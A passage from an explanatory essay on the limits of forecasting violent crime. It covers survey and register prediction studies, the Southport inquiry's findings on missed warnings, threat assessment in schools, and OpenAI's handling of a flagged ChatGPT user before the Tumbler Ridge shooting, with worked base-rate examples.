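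R² is based on squared errors, so the best score for grades, 0.19, means the typical error was only 10% smaller than it would have been from guessing the average every time. For a yes-or-no outcome, if the forecasts are well calibrated, R² equals the difference between the average forecast for people who had the outcome and the average for those who didn't. A score of 0.05 for eviction means that families who were later evicted had an average forecast of about 11%, compared with 6% for the rest.

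When an outcome is rare, a method can have a low R² and still rank people usefully. The method in the invented town had an R² of only 0.04, but the people it flagged offended at 25 times the rate of the others. The eviction result is therefore weaker evidence against forecasting than it looks. The result for grades is more discouraging because every child has grades, so the outcome is not rare.

### Fights, weapons and arrests

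Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used data from the same families to try to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, including several offences. They trained up to 15,160 models per outcome on data from birth to age 9, then tested the selected models on families left out of training. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the models did no better than guessing the average.

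| At age 15 | Reported by | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive behaviour (a scale combining many answers) | Carer | 0.27 |
| Ever suspended or expelled | Carer | 0.20 |
| Got into a serious physical fight | Child | 0.06 |
| Delinquent behaviour (a scale) | Child | 0.05 |
| Ever stopped by the police | Child | 0.05 |
| Ever arrested | Carer | −0.01 |
| Hurt someone badly enough to need bandages or medical care | Child | −0.01 |
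| Used or threatened to use a weapon to get something | Child | −0.01 |

The models could predict to some extent which nine-year-olds would become aggressive teenagers, but not which would injure somebody. A scale is easier to predict than a single act because averaging many answers cancels out some of the noise. Carers' reports were also generally more predictable than children's, but the R² for carers' reports of whether the child physically attacked people was 0.00.

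These zeros show that thousands of models and a very detailed survey weren't enough to find a useful ranking, but they don't prove that childhood records contain no information about violence. Cantrell and colleagues had at most 2,121 families, and presumably few 15-year-olds have threatened anyone with a weapon, so the models had few cases to learn from. The margin of error for arrest reaches 0.03, which might still allow a useful ranking if arrests were rare.

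### Bella, Charles, Lola and Hennessey

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They chose many of them because the child's grades were much better or worse than the best model predicted, and the main interviewer didn't know which families these were.

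They divided the error into two parts. Let *X* stand for everything recorded about a child, *Y* for the child's grades and *f*(*X*) for the forecast. Then

average of (*Y* − *f*(*X*))² = average variance of *Y* among children with the same *X* + average of (*f*(*X*) − mean *Y* for that *X*)²

Children with the same *X* form a reference class, the narrowest one that the records allow. The first term measures how far their outcomes differ from the group's average. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error, because a model has to give all these children the same forecast and so must be wrong about some of them. This holds even if determinism is true, since the term depends on what the records contain. The second term, learning error, measures how far the model's forecast is from the group's true average.

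The interviews turned up three sources of irreducible error, one of which is events that happen after the data end. Bella was a happy child with two employed parents. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to fail at school and eventually dropped out. Charles attended school online, and for one term he did so from the basement instead of the dining room and played video games there. He reported an average grade of 1.75 out of 4 that term, while the model had predicted 3.15. His mother banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

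Other facts existed early enough to inform the forecast, but nobody recorded them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, and an elderly neighbour got the girl ready for school every morning. Lola's grades were well above the forecast. The survey also recorded some facts too crudely. Hennessey, at nine, said she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the worst answer available. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. The model predicted a GPA of 2.71 for Hennessey, and she got 1.25.

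Learning error arises because the teams had so many facts about so few children. If each of the 12,942 facts were a yes or a no, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 facts and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities from data on 2,121 children.

| Source of error | Better model, same data | More children | More or better facts |
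| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Events after the data end | No help | No help | Only if collected later |
| Facts never recorded | No help | No help | Helps |
| Facts recorded crudely | No help | No help | Helps |
| Pattern not learned | Helps | Helps | Can make it worse |

A better model can therefore reduce only the error in the last row. Adding more facts without also adding more children can increase that error because it creates more combinations to learn about.

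Forty interviews can show that each source of error exists but can't measure its size, and someone explaining a bad year afterwards will usually find a cause. The competition results give a rough indication of size. Salganik and colleagues found that the size of an error depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on the team's technique. This suggests the main problem was missing information, although models that learn from the same children may also share learning errors.

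### The one per cent

People who think forecasting can work often point out that a few people commit most violent crime. Falk, Wallinius and colleagues examined the records of nearly 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980 in *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime convictions* (2013). About 4% had at least one conviction for violence between 1973 and 2004. The 1% of the population with three or more accounted for 63% of these convictions.

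Falk and colleagues defined that 1% by their convictions, so nobody can use the definition to pick them out before they offend. The police could prevent a great deal of violence if they could find these people in childhood, but the figure is not evidence that this is possible.

Better evidence comes from Dunedin in New Zealand, where researchers have followed 1,037 people born in 1972 and 1973. *The Dunedin study after half a century* reports that more than 90% of the living members took part at almost every age up to 45, so the study has lost few of the people with chaotic lives who often drop out of surveys. In 2016 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that 22% of the cohort accounted for 81% of its criminal convictions and most of its welfare benefits and nights in hospital. They too defined the group by what its members did as adults, but childhood poverty, maltreatment, low IQ scores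 and poor self-control predicted fairly strongly who would end up in it.

In the same study, Terrie Moffitt and her colleagues compared children by self-control. Among the fifth with the least self-control, 43% had a criminal conviction by the age of 32, compared with 13% of the fifth with the most. Childhood measures can therefore help predict later offending, but most of the children with the least self-control had no conviction, and the figures include every kind of crime.

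Most offenders can come from a small group even though most of that group never offends. The share of a group that offends is

base rate × (share of all offenders who are in the group) / (group's share of the population)

In the invented town of 100,000 people, 1,000 residents, or 1%, will commit a serious violent offence. If the 10,000 residents with the worst childhoods include 60% of these offenders, then 600 of the 10,000, or 6%, will offend. The other 9,400 will never commit such an offence. A prison psychologist who meets the 600 but not the 9,400 may easily come to think that a terrible childhood can be used to forecast who will offend.

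Real risk groups show a similar pattern. *Child and adolescent psychiatric patients and later criminality* traced former patients in Sweden, about 1,400 judging by its percentages. Among them, 17% of the males and 4% of the females had committed violent crimes, mostly assaults. The 2,365 recorded crimes included one murder and two cases of manslaughter.

The most serious offences are rare even among violent people. *Psychiatric and neurological disorders in late adolescence* followed Swedish conscripts from 1969–70 until 2006 and counted 2,532 convictions for violence, of which 22 were for homicide. A method that identified every violent man in that cohort with no false alarms would still be wrong about 99% of the time if it were used to forecast homicide.

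Single risk factors are much weaker than that imaginary method. In 2018 Seena Fazel and colleagues published an umbrella review of 22 meta-analyses of risk factors for violence. They estimated how much violence would disappear if each factor were eliminated, assuming that the factor causes violence. The estimate was about 15% for drug and alcohol disorders, the largest among psychiatric factors, and about 12% for witnessing or suffering violence in childhood. These are good reasons to treat addiction and protect children, but most violence would remain, and neither factor helps much in predicting whether a particular child will become violent.

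### Lives as sentences

The optimists' best-known result is life2vec, which Germans Savcisens and colleagues described in 2024. They used Danish registers to write out each person's life as a sequence of events, such as a new job, a diagnosis or a change of address, and trained a model on these sequences much as a language model is trained on text. The model was better than life tables, logistic regression and other neural networks at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. It also predicted people's answers to questions about their personality, but the researchers did not use it to predict crime.

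*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested this approach against others. In 2024, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some trained models on a survey with outcomes for about 1,000 people, while others used government registers with outcomes for about 4 million. Predictions were scored using F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

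| Method | Data | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regression on age, sex, partner, children and education | Registers | 0.19 |
| life2vec, adapted to the task | Registers | 0.57 |
| Large language model, adapted to the task | Registers | 0.57 |
| Decision trees (best entry) | Registers | 0.59 |
| Regression on stated intentions alone | Survey | 0.64 |
| Decision trees (best entry) | Survey | 0.76 |

The register models were three times as good as the simple regression, so the optimists are right that detailed records can help a lot. The best model identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it flagged had one. The second figure was that high partly because the base rate was high, with 15% of people in the registers having a child. The likelihood ratio was about 7, much the same as in the invented town, where only 7% of flags were right because the base rate was much lower.

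The survey models did better still, partly because more of the people in the survey had children. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey's lead shrank but didn't disappear. Its main advantage was that it had asked people whether they intended to have a child. Without those answers, performance dropped substantially, and no other variable made up for them. The answers were more useful for prediction than 25 years of official records on the whole population. Police would struggle to collect similar answers about crime, because people are much less willing to disclose plans to commit murder than plans to have a child.

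Newer projects start from large language models. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) turned life events from long-running surveys into short written records and used them to train a 24-billion-parameter language model on 18 kinds of task. Surveys follow too few people to train a model like life2vec, and Liu and colleagues hope that a language model's general knowledge will make up for the shortage of data. In Lundberg and colleagues' terms, this is an attempt to reduce learning error.

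*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents Chiron, a model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. It predicted individuals' responses correctly 50% of the time on average across 29 areas, compared with 39–42% for leading general-purpose language models. That is a real improvement, but most of the targets were answers that the researchers had hidden from a questionnaire the person had already filled in, so no life event, such as a father's death, could intervene between the data and the outcome. Chiron's result shows that a person's answers are related to one another, but not that a model can forecast what the person will do in six years' time.

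### Whether stronger AI would raise the ceiling

Training on more people would probably not improve predictions much, at least for births. Sivak and colleagues retrained the best register model on samples of different sizes and found that its predictions improved little beyond about 100,000 people. Very different methods reached similar scores. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child, and combining the models didn't help.

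The teams were working in 2024, though, and language models have improved a lot since then. Cantrell and colleagues also left out the newest methods, including models first trained on many other datasets. A stronger model might find patterns that the tested models missed. It might also use material that surveys and registers leave out, as GPT-5 did with the transcripts of parole hearings. That extra information would reduce some of the error that Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible.

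Sivak and colleagues estimated how much predictions of births could still improve. They simulated a population in which age, partnership and intentions were all known and only conception, miscarriage and failed contraception were left to chance. The best possible F1 for the register data was between 0.88 and 0.96, far above the teams' 0.59. Better data and methods may close some of that gap. The rest may come from other kinds of chance, such as meeting a partner or losing a job, which the simulation left out.

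Nobody has a comparable estimate for violent crime, which has no equivalent of the monthly odds of conception. The ceiling on predictability is probably lower, since a killing also depends on what the victim does and on whether and when the two people meet. However good the AI, a forecaster in Bella's ninth year could not have predicted that her father was about to die.

Data collected closer to the outcome would help predict such events. Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions to work better over very short periods, such as a day, and when an earlier outcome predicts a later one well. A forecaster who kept updating a man's record would learn that he had lost his job, then separated from his partner, then made threats and obtained a knife. Each update would improve the forecast, but by the end the forecaster would be detecting an intention the man already had.

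## The Southport attacker: warning signs and hindsight

A teenager in north-west England told the public bodies dealing with him that he wanted to kill someone, which is information that surveys and registers lack. On 29 July 2024, aged 17, he attacked a children's dance class in Southport with a kitchen knife. He murdered three girls, Bebe King, Elsie Dot Stancombe and Alice da Silva Aguiar, and tried to murder eight other children and two adults.

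Sir Adrian Fulford, a former appeal court judge, led a public inquiry into how this happened. In the Southport Inquiry's *Phase 1 report* (2026), he calls the attacker only AR and goes through his dealings with schools, police, doctors and social workers. These were the main warnings:

| Date | What AR did | What the authorities did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2019, aged 13 | Told a children's helpline he wanted to kill a pupil, and told police he had taken a knife to school about ten times | His school expelled him, and the council assigned a family support service |
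| November and early December 2019 | Looked up school shootings at his new school and asked for a picture of a severed head | First referral to Prevent, closed after eight weeks |
| 11 December 2019 | Went back to his old school with a knife and a modified hockey stick to attack the pupil, and hit someone else | He pleaded guilty to assault and weapons offences, and got ten months of youth supervision |
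| February 2021 | Came to notice over Instagram posts praising Colonel Gaddafi's regime in Libya | Second referral, closed after two weeks |
| April 2021 | Looked at material about an attack at London Bridge | Third referral, closed after two weeks |
| 17 March 2022, aged 15 | Went missing with a kitchen knife, and told the police who found him on a bus that he had wanted to stab someone | Police took him home |

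Prevent is the British programme for stopping people from becoming terrorists. Schools, councils and other public bodies must refer anyone they believe is susceptible to radicalisation. Counter-terrorism police assess the referral and can send it to a Channel panel, where police, councils and health services arrange support together. AR was referred three times, but officers never sent his case to a panel because they saw no sign of a terrorist ideology. Fulford concluded that they should have done so each time. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament in *The Southport Inquiry* that turning him away for lack of a fixed ideology went against the guidance of the time, and that officers had judged each referral separately instead of together.

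Some warnings became weaker as organisations passed them on. According to The Justice Gap's *Inquiry condemns agencies for ‘foreseeable and avoidable’ Southport attack* (2026), AR told police in 2019 that he had been "pretty certain" he would use the knife. Police told the council's safeguarding team that he "may" use it "if things escalated". The youth justice staff who later supervised him apparently didn't know that he had talked about using it. They rated his risk of causing serious harm as medium, and nine months later as low.

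Agencies did not learn of other facts until after the murders. AR downloaded an Al-Qaeda training manual in 2021, bought castor beans and equipment for making the poison ricin in January 2022, and ordered three machetes in 2023. His father hid one of the machetes on top of a wardrobe and did not tell the authorities.

### Three ways the attack might not have happened

When he presented the report, Fulford said of the attack, "It could have been, and it should have been, prevented" (Lopez, *Victims at the heart of a damning inquiry*). He blamed five overlapping failures. No agency took charge of the danger AR posed to others. Agencies lost or didn't share what they knew, excused his violence as a product of his autism, and hardly looked at what he did online. His parents obstructed the people trying to deal with him and kept quiet about his weapons.

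The finding rests on three different claims about what would have happened otherwise, and each depends on different things going right:

| If this had happened | Fulford's conclusion | What else had to go right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AR's parents had reported what they knew in late July 2024 | No attack | Police find the weapons, and a court or the council keeps him from leaving home for a few days |
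| Police had arrested him on 17 March 2022 | Probably no attack | Police search his home, and custody, treatment or supervision works for 28 months |
| Proper arrangements had existed from December 2019 | "Highly likely" no attack | A new system controls or changes him for four and a half years |

The evidence for the first claim is very strong. On 22 July 2024 AR booked a taxi to his old school. His father believed AR had a knife in his rucksack and begged the driver not to take him. AR's parents then saw several of his weapons when they cleaned his room. They knew he meant to attack someone, and if they had called the police, officers would have come to a house containing ricin.

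The second is weaker but still reasonable. A search in 2022 would have found the castor beans and the manual, and the authorities would then have taken him much more seriously. But he was 15, and nobody knows how long a court would have detained him or what he would have done afterwards.

The third claim requires the most guesswork, and "highly likely" looks too confident. There is good reason to expect a better result if a single body had been in charge of the case, because it would have had several chances to stop him. But it would also have needed an intervention that worked. In the Government Office for Science's *Current evidence around the cause of violence-fixated individuals* (2026), experts who met in March 2025 report only limited evidence that any intervention works for people like AR.

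### What hindsight does to judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. He had people read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been, based on the account. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Other groups were told that the Gurkhas had won or that the war had ended in stalemate, and they also rated the outcome they were given as more likely.

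In a second experiment, he asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they didn't, but their figures were still too high. Later he warned people about the bias and asked them to avoid it, which made little difference.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgements of blame in 1995. They asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about a quarter said yes. Others read that the city had decided against the precaution and that a flood had followed. More than half of them called the city negligent, though they had the same evidence about the risk. Telling people to guard against hindsight didn't help.

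Lopez reports that Fulford said he had put hindsight out of his mind. He surely meant it, but Fischhoff's subjects also thought they were ignoring the outcome when they were not. What people wrote about AR before the attack is a better check.

The best evidence for Fulford's view comes from The Acorns School, which took AR after his expulsion, made all three Prevent referrals and warned of the danger in advance. On 4 December 2019 its staff told police that he might "fall through the cracks" and that there was "potential for a serious incident". That forecast came true a week later, when he took the hockey stick and a knife to his old school and attacked a pupil there. In May 2020 the deputy head warned that the risk he posed to the school had increased.

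Other people who met him judged him differently. The council worker and the youth justice officer who received the deputy head's warning in 2020 both disagreed with it. In January 2022 the school itself decided not to tell Prevent that he had said violence was sometimes necessary. In February 2024 his case manager at the children's mental health service recorded his risk to others as "none". People running an inquiry already know who was right, so they will naturally quote the school and criticise the case manager.

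But many of the reassuring opinions came from people who hadn't seen the whole file. The psychiatrist who found no thoughts of harming others in August 2022 didn't know most of AR's history of violence. AR's later quiet was also misleading as a sign of lower risk, because during the two years he hardly left the house, he was buying weapons and refusing to see nearly everyone who tried to visit. Fulford points out that nothing had happened to show the danger had passed.

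### The other people in the files

An inquiry into one attack starts with the attacker and works backwards, as the London analysts did when they built a questionnaire from 30 domestic murders. Working backwards can show that there were warnings, but not how often similar warnings occur without an attack.

Prevent received 8,778 referrals in the year to March 2025, according to Home Office statistics. According to the Children's Commissioner for England's *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026), 4,715 of these concerned children, up from 2,918 in 2016–17. About 3,300 of the children's cases (71%) had no clear ideology. Many of these children talk constantly about weapons, idolise famous attackers or share videos of beheadings, so AR's behaviour at school would have stood out less at the time than it does now.

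Very few people referred to Prevent go on to carry out a serious attack. Besides AR, the known cases include Ahmed Hassan, who bombed a London train in 2017, Khairi Saadallah, who murdered three men in Reading in 2020, and Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the MP David Amess in 2021. If five of one year's 8,778 referrals involved people who later carried out a serious attack, which is a deliberately high guess, about one referral in 1,750 would be a correct forecast. Among referred people who were also flagged by a model as strong as the Chicago shooting model, with a likelihood ratio of 23, the figure would be about one in 77.

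The comparison is a little unfair to Fulford, who didn't rely on the referrals alone. Few of the referred children have armed themselves, travelled to a school to kill a particular pupil, attacked someone there, and later told police they had wanted to stab somebody else. AR belonged to a much smaller and more dangerous group. But nobody has counted its members or followed them up, so the proportion who go on to kill is unknown. If it were one in 50, the risk would be very high by ordinary standards, but a forecast that any given member would kill would still be wrong 98% of the time.

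The experts convened by the Government Office for Science define violence-fixated individuals as people who are fixated on violence and may intend to inflict it but have no clear ideology. They say these people are harder for systems like Prevent to identify because each is "unique and complex", with risk factors such as early trauma, grievances, mental illness and online activity combining differently from case to case. They also cite an FBI study in which 25% of active shooters had a diagnosed mental illness, and repeat its warning that such a common condition shouldn't be treated as a predictor of violence.

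Attacks like this one are hard to predict partly because Britain has had only a handful, too few to show which combinations of risk factors matter. Each person's uniqueness can't be the whole explanation, since every motorist is unique too, yet insurers can estimate their risk because they have millions of crashes to learn from.

*The Prevent Counter-Terrorism Strategy After Southport* compares AR with the man who committed the Plymouth murders three years earlier, in 2021. Someone had proposed referring that man to Prevent, but officials judged, as they did with AR, that he was not a terrorism risk. Two such cases are good evidence of a gap in the system, but they don't make it any easier to tell which of thousands of worrying teenagers will commit a similar attack.

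### Some violence, or this attack?

IBTimes UK's *Southport Inquiry Finds the Murders of Three Girls 'Foreseeable and Avoidable'* quotes Fulford as saying that "some form of grave violence" had been "clearly, repeatedly and unambiguously signposted". He doesn't claim that anyone could have predicted an attack on a dance class.

AR's known threats concerned pupils at his old school, and at home he attacked his father. A week before the murders, he still wanted to go to the school. If police had believed every warning and guarded the school gate, they would have been in the wrong place on 29 July. The school was on holiday, and AR took a taxi to a studio full of children he had never met.

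A forecast of "grave violence" is also broad and gives no date. It could have justified watching AR closely for years, but it couldn't have given the dance teacher a reason to lock the door on the day of the attack.

### A boy with a knife on a bus

On 17 March 2022, AR had a knife in a public place, which is a crime, and told police officers what he had wanted to do with it, so they didn't need a forecast to identify the offence or his intention. The two constables who dealt with him were still in training and knew very little of his past. The force soon closed the case because it attributed his behaviour to his mental health. Police Professional's *‘Fundamental failure’ by police and agencies to assess risk* reports that Lancashire Constabulary accepts it had an opportunity to arrest him.

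This is the strongest part of Fulford's case, and it depends little on hindsight. An arrest would have been right even if AR had never hurt anyone again. The test from Chicago and Pasco County, which weighs the benefit of acting on a correct flag against the harm of acting on a wrong one, also supports an arrest. Arresting and searching a boy who has already broken the law does him little undeserved harm, so even a small chance of preventing a murder justifies it.

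Investigating an act still involves some forecasting, because the police must decide how much effort each case deserves. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) warns that rising referrals are putting Prevent under growing pressure, and that its panels are discussing more borderline cases, which makes inconsistent decisions more likely. But it is much easier to rank children by what they have done, such as carrying a knife with a stated purpose, than by what they seem likely to become.

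The auditors found that Prevent benefits the people it supports, but concluded that proving it reduces terrorism is inherently hard. Most children referred to Prevent receive no support from it. The Children's Commissioner for England found that at least 65% of referrals from schools and colleges were returned to them, and that 93% of the returned children had received no help from Prevent.

The Commissioner wants local safeguarding teams that include counter-terrorism police to assess these children instead. Fulford is more doubtful about child protection because its staff look mainly for dangers to the child, which he thinks is partly why they overlooked the danger from AR. He wants a single body in charge of children who pose a high risk of serious harm, and a risk assessment that schools, doctors, social workers and police can all use. The second phase of his inquiry, due to report in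 spring 2027, is considering both. *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance* (Merrick, 2026) reports evidence to the inquiry that councils need guidance on violent people so that they don't have to decide whether someone is a potential terrorist.

Two other proposals would let the authorities act earlier. Mahmood told Parliament that planning an attack without an ideology was not a crime, and promised a law to make it one. The law would cover conduct well short of an attempt, which McCulloch and Pickering would call pre-crime, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the person had a plan. Fulford also wants his second phase to consider powers to monitor or restrict a dangerous child's use of the internet. These powers would depend more on predicting what the child will do, though he would limit them to children who have already been seriously violent.

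### Threat assessment

American investigators faced the same problem after a series of school shootings in the 1990s. The FBI published *The School Shooter* in 2000. In 2002 the Secret Service and the Department of Education published the study that Ritchie cites, which covered 37 school attacks. Both reports rejected the use of a profile, a list of traits by which a school could recognise a future attacker.

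The Secret Service found that the 41 school attackers it studied had little in common. Almost two-thirds came from two-parent families, and 41% were getting mostly As and Bs. Many had felt bullied, as have millions of pupils who never shoot anyone. The FBI warned that a checklist of traits would label many harmless pupils as dangerous.

The attackers had mostly behaviour in common. Nearly all had done something beforehand that worried other people, and somebody else usually knew what they had in mind. Yet only 17% had threatened their target directly. The Secret Service therefore distinguishes making a threat from posing one. A pupil may shout "I'll kill you" in a corridor without being dangerous, or collect ammunition without having threatened anyone.

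The FBI calls it "leakage" when someone reveals a coming attack, on purpose or not. They usually reveal it to a friend, though it may be to a relative or, as at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, an AI company. In the FBI's later study of 63 active shooters, 56% had leaked their intentions. AR leaked his earlier plans to a helpline, a school and the police, but only his family saw the signs of his last plan.

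The best-studied method for assessing threats in schools comes from the psychologist Dewey Cornell and colleagues in Virginia. When somebody reports a threat, a team interviews the pupil who made it and any witnesses. The team usually includes a school leader, a psychologist and a police officer. If the threat was a joke or a flash of temper, and the pupil can explain it and put it right, the team takes no further action. Otherwise it warns the intended victim, looks for a plan and a weapon, and arranges supervision and help, which it reviews as circumstances change.

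The team starts with far fewer people than a forecast does. It can also collect new facts instead of only reweighing old ones, as a formula does. Police would have learned more from a search of AR's bedroom in March 2022 than from any score calculated from his file.

Whether it prevents killings is much less certain. Cornell's team tried the method in 35 Virginia schools, which dealt with 188 threats. About 70% turned out not to be serious, and as far as the schools knew, no pupil carried out a threat. This is encouraging, but hardly any threats are carried out anyway. Even with no cases in 188, the true rate could be as high as 1.6%, and the study had no comparison group to show what would have happened without the teams. The 2012 randomised trial had worthwhile results, but they don't show a fall in violence. Pupils who made threats were more likely to get counselling and less likely to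 get a long suspension if their school used the method.

A trial that measured shootings would have to be enormous. If one school in 10,000 had a shooting each year, researchers would need about 50 shootings in the comparison schools to have a good chance of detecting the effect of a method that halved the number. They would have to follow about 50,000 schools with the method and 50,000 without it for ten years, or roughly every state school in America.

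The Secret Service has also examined 67 plots against American schools that were never carried out, many of them because a classmate reported what the plotter had said. Some of these plotters would probably have abandoned their plans anyway, so intervention probably prevented fewer than 67 attacks. In Britain, police and health staff have worked together since 2006 in the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, which deals with people obsessed with politicians and the royal family. Researchers there found that these people caused fewer problems in the year after the centre intervened than in the year before. But the centre takes people on when their behaviour is at its worst, and many would have calmed down without it.

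The method was never tried in AR's case. The Acorns School asked for a joint assessment of his risk after the hockey stick attack and got no response. The specialist mental health service for young people who may be dangerous closed his file in March 2020 without a structured assessment, because he was still waiting for an autism diagnosis. The diagnosis came nine months later, and nobody reopened the file.

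## The Tumbler Ridge attacker: warning signs in ChatGPT conversations

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. She then went to her former school, shot dead five pupils and an educational assistant, and killed herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

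Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system had detected the attacker's account, O'Leary (2026) wrote, and staff reviewed it to decide whether the attacker had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not tell the police, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

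OpenAI was therefore willing to report an intention it had found, but not to predict that a user would form one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375* describes the conversations as scenarios involving gun violence. Someone preparing an attack might write such scenarios, but so might a novelist or someone who only fantasises about an attack. If Van Rootselaar had not yet decided to attack anyone in June 2025, the reviewers had no plan to find, and a call to the police would have rested on a prediction made before any intention existed.

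OpenAI has since lowered its threshold. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will tell the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it found it today. She dates the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, so some of the changes probably came before the attack, but they wouldn't affect old cases unless somebody reopened them.

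OpenAI also has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed Van Rootselaar's second account, which the company found only after her name became public. O'Leary promised to improve that system, periodically review the cut-offs for automated flags, and set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.

She wrote two days after a meeting that had gone badly. Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the minister, Evan Solomon, was disappointed that OpenAI had brought no substantial new measures. He said Canadians expected AI companies to pass on credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way". Turki's *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police.

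### From a flag to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for dangerous users. Software reviews conversations and behaviour at a scale human staff could not manage. It includes classifiers, which are trained to sort text into categories such as "threat" and "harmless". Other tools compare uploaded files with known illegal ones, or use a language model to reason about what a user is doing.

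Trained staff then review the flagged messages, the conversation around them and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against fixed criteria. OpenAI tells the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". For most bans, it tells only the user, who can appeal.

The human review stage exists because people discuss violence for many reasons, such as asking about the news, writing thrillers, studying history, or being frightened or angry. OpenAI accepts that software can detect a worrying signal without identifying what the user means. A reviewer can see, for example, that the previous forty messages were about the plot of a novel, but can't question the user, visit the house or speak to a parent, all of which a school's threat assessment team can do.

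### Screening a billion people

Suppose a company has 1.2 billion users, about as many as use ChatGPT each week, and 100 of them will carry out a serious attack in the next year. Its software flags 90% of the future attackers and one in 100,000 other users. That is 90 future attackers and about 12,000 other people, so fewer than 1% of the people it flags are future attackers.

That software would be far better than anything else in this field. Its likelihood ratio is 90,000, compared with about 23 for the Chicago shooting model. It still produces mostly false alarms because the prior odds are about 1 to 12 million. The result depends heavily on the false positive rate:

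| False positive rate | Attackers flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 1,200,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 12,000 | 1 in 134 |
| 1 in 10 million | 90 | 120 | 3 in 7 |

A sensitivity of 90% is also probably too high, because some attackers never use a chatbot and others use one only for unrelated tasks such as homework. A company would struggle to measure the true figure. It can easily estimate its false alarms, since nearly every flag is one, but it learns that it missed an attacker only when that person turns out to have had an account.

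The software can still be useful. In the middle row, it flags about 12,000 of the 1.2 billion people, including 90 of the 100 attackers. That is about 33 flags a day, which a small team could read. It is harder to decide which of the 12,000 to report to the police.

### Plans, targets and preparation

A stated plan, a named target or a newly bought weapon is much stronger evidence than violent talk, because it suggests that the person has already formed an intention. It also gives the police something to check. Suppose 60 of the 90 flagged attackers, and 1% of the other 12,000 people flagged, have named a target and described getting a weapon. A company that refers only these people to the police will refer 60 attackers and 120 others. One in three of the people referred is then an attacker, but 40 of the 100 attackers are never referred.

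A looser rule would also cover people whose messages alarm the reviewers but contain no plan. The figures in the table are invented, like the rest of the example, but any real company has to make the same trade:

| Who is referred | Attackers | Others | Referrals that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with a named target and a weapon | 60 | 120 | 33% |
| Also people who alarm reviewers without a stated plan | 80 | 1,200 | 6% |
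| Everyone flagged | 90 | 12,000 | 0.7% |

Moving from the first rule to the second would refer 20 more attackers to the police, but would also add 1,080 mistaken referrals, or 54 for each extra attacker. Whether that is too many depends on how the police respond. If a referral prevented half of the attacks, and each attack would have killed eight people as at Tumbler Ridge, the change would save about four lives for every 54 unnecessary doorstep conversations. Most people would accept that. They would be much less willing to accept 54 armed raids, especially on people who had told a chatbot they were in severe distress.

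Whether a call in June 2025 would have saved anyone also depends on how the police would have responded. Van Rootselaar already had a history of contact with the police over her mental health, according to AM 920 The Answer's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. Officers who knew her might have taken the messages very seriously, or they might have treated the call as one more mental health report, as the Lancashire police did when they found a boy with a knife on a bus. To prevent the attack, their response would have had to remain effective for eight months.

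### What the companies publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports how often governments asked for users' data, but not how many people the company has referred to the police over violence. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months, it received ten and disclosed data in one case. OpenAI's policy is to disclose data without a legal order only if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

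The same page lists 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation sent in six months to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house. American companies must by law report such material when they find it. The comparison with violence is imperfect, because an abusive image is itself illegal and software can often match it to a known one, whereas most conversations about killing break no law. Even so, researchers at Stanford found in 2024 that police forces struggled to tell which reports were urgent.

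Facebook's suicide prevention work is a closer comparison to violence referrals. The company uses software and human reviewers to find users who may be suicidal, and said in 2018 that it had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people in a year. That figure doesn't show how many of them would have come to harm without help.

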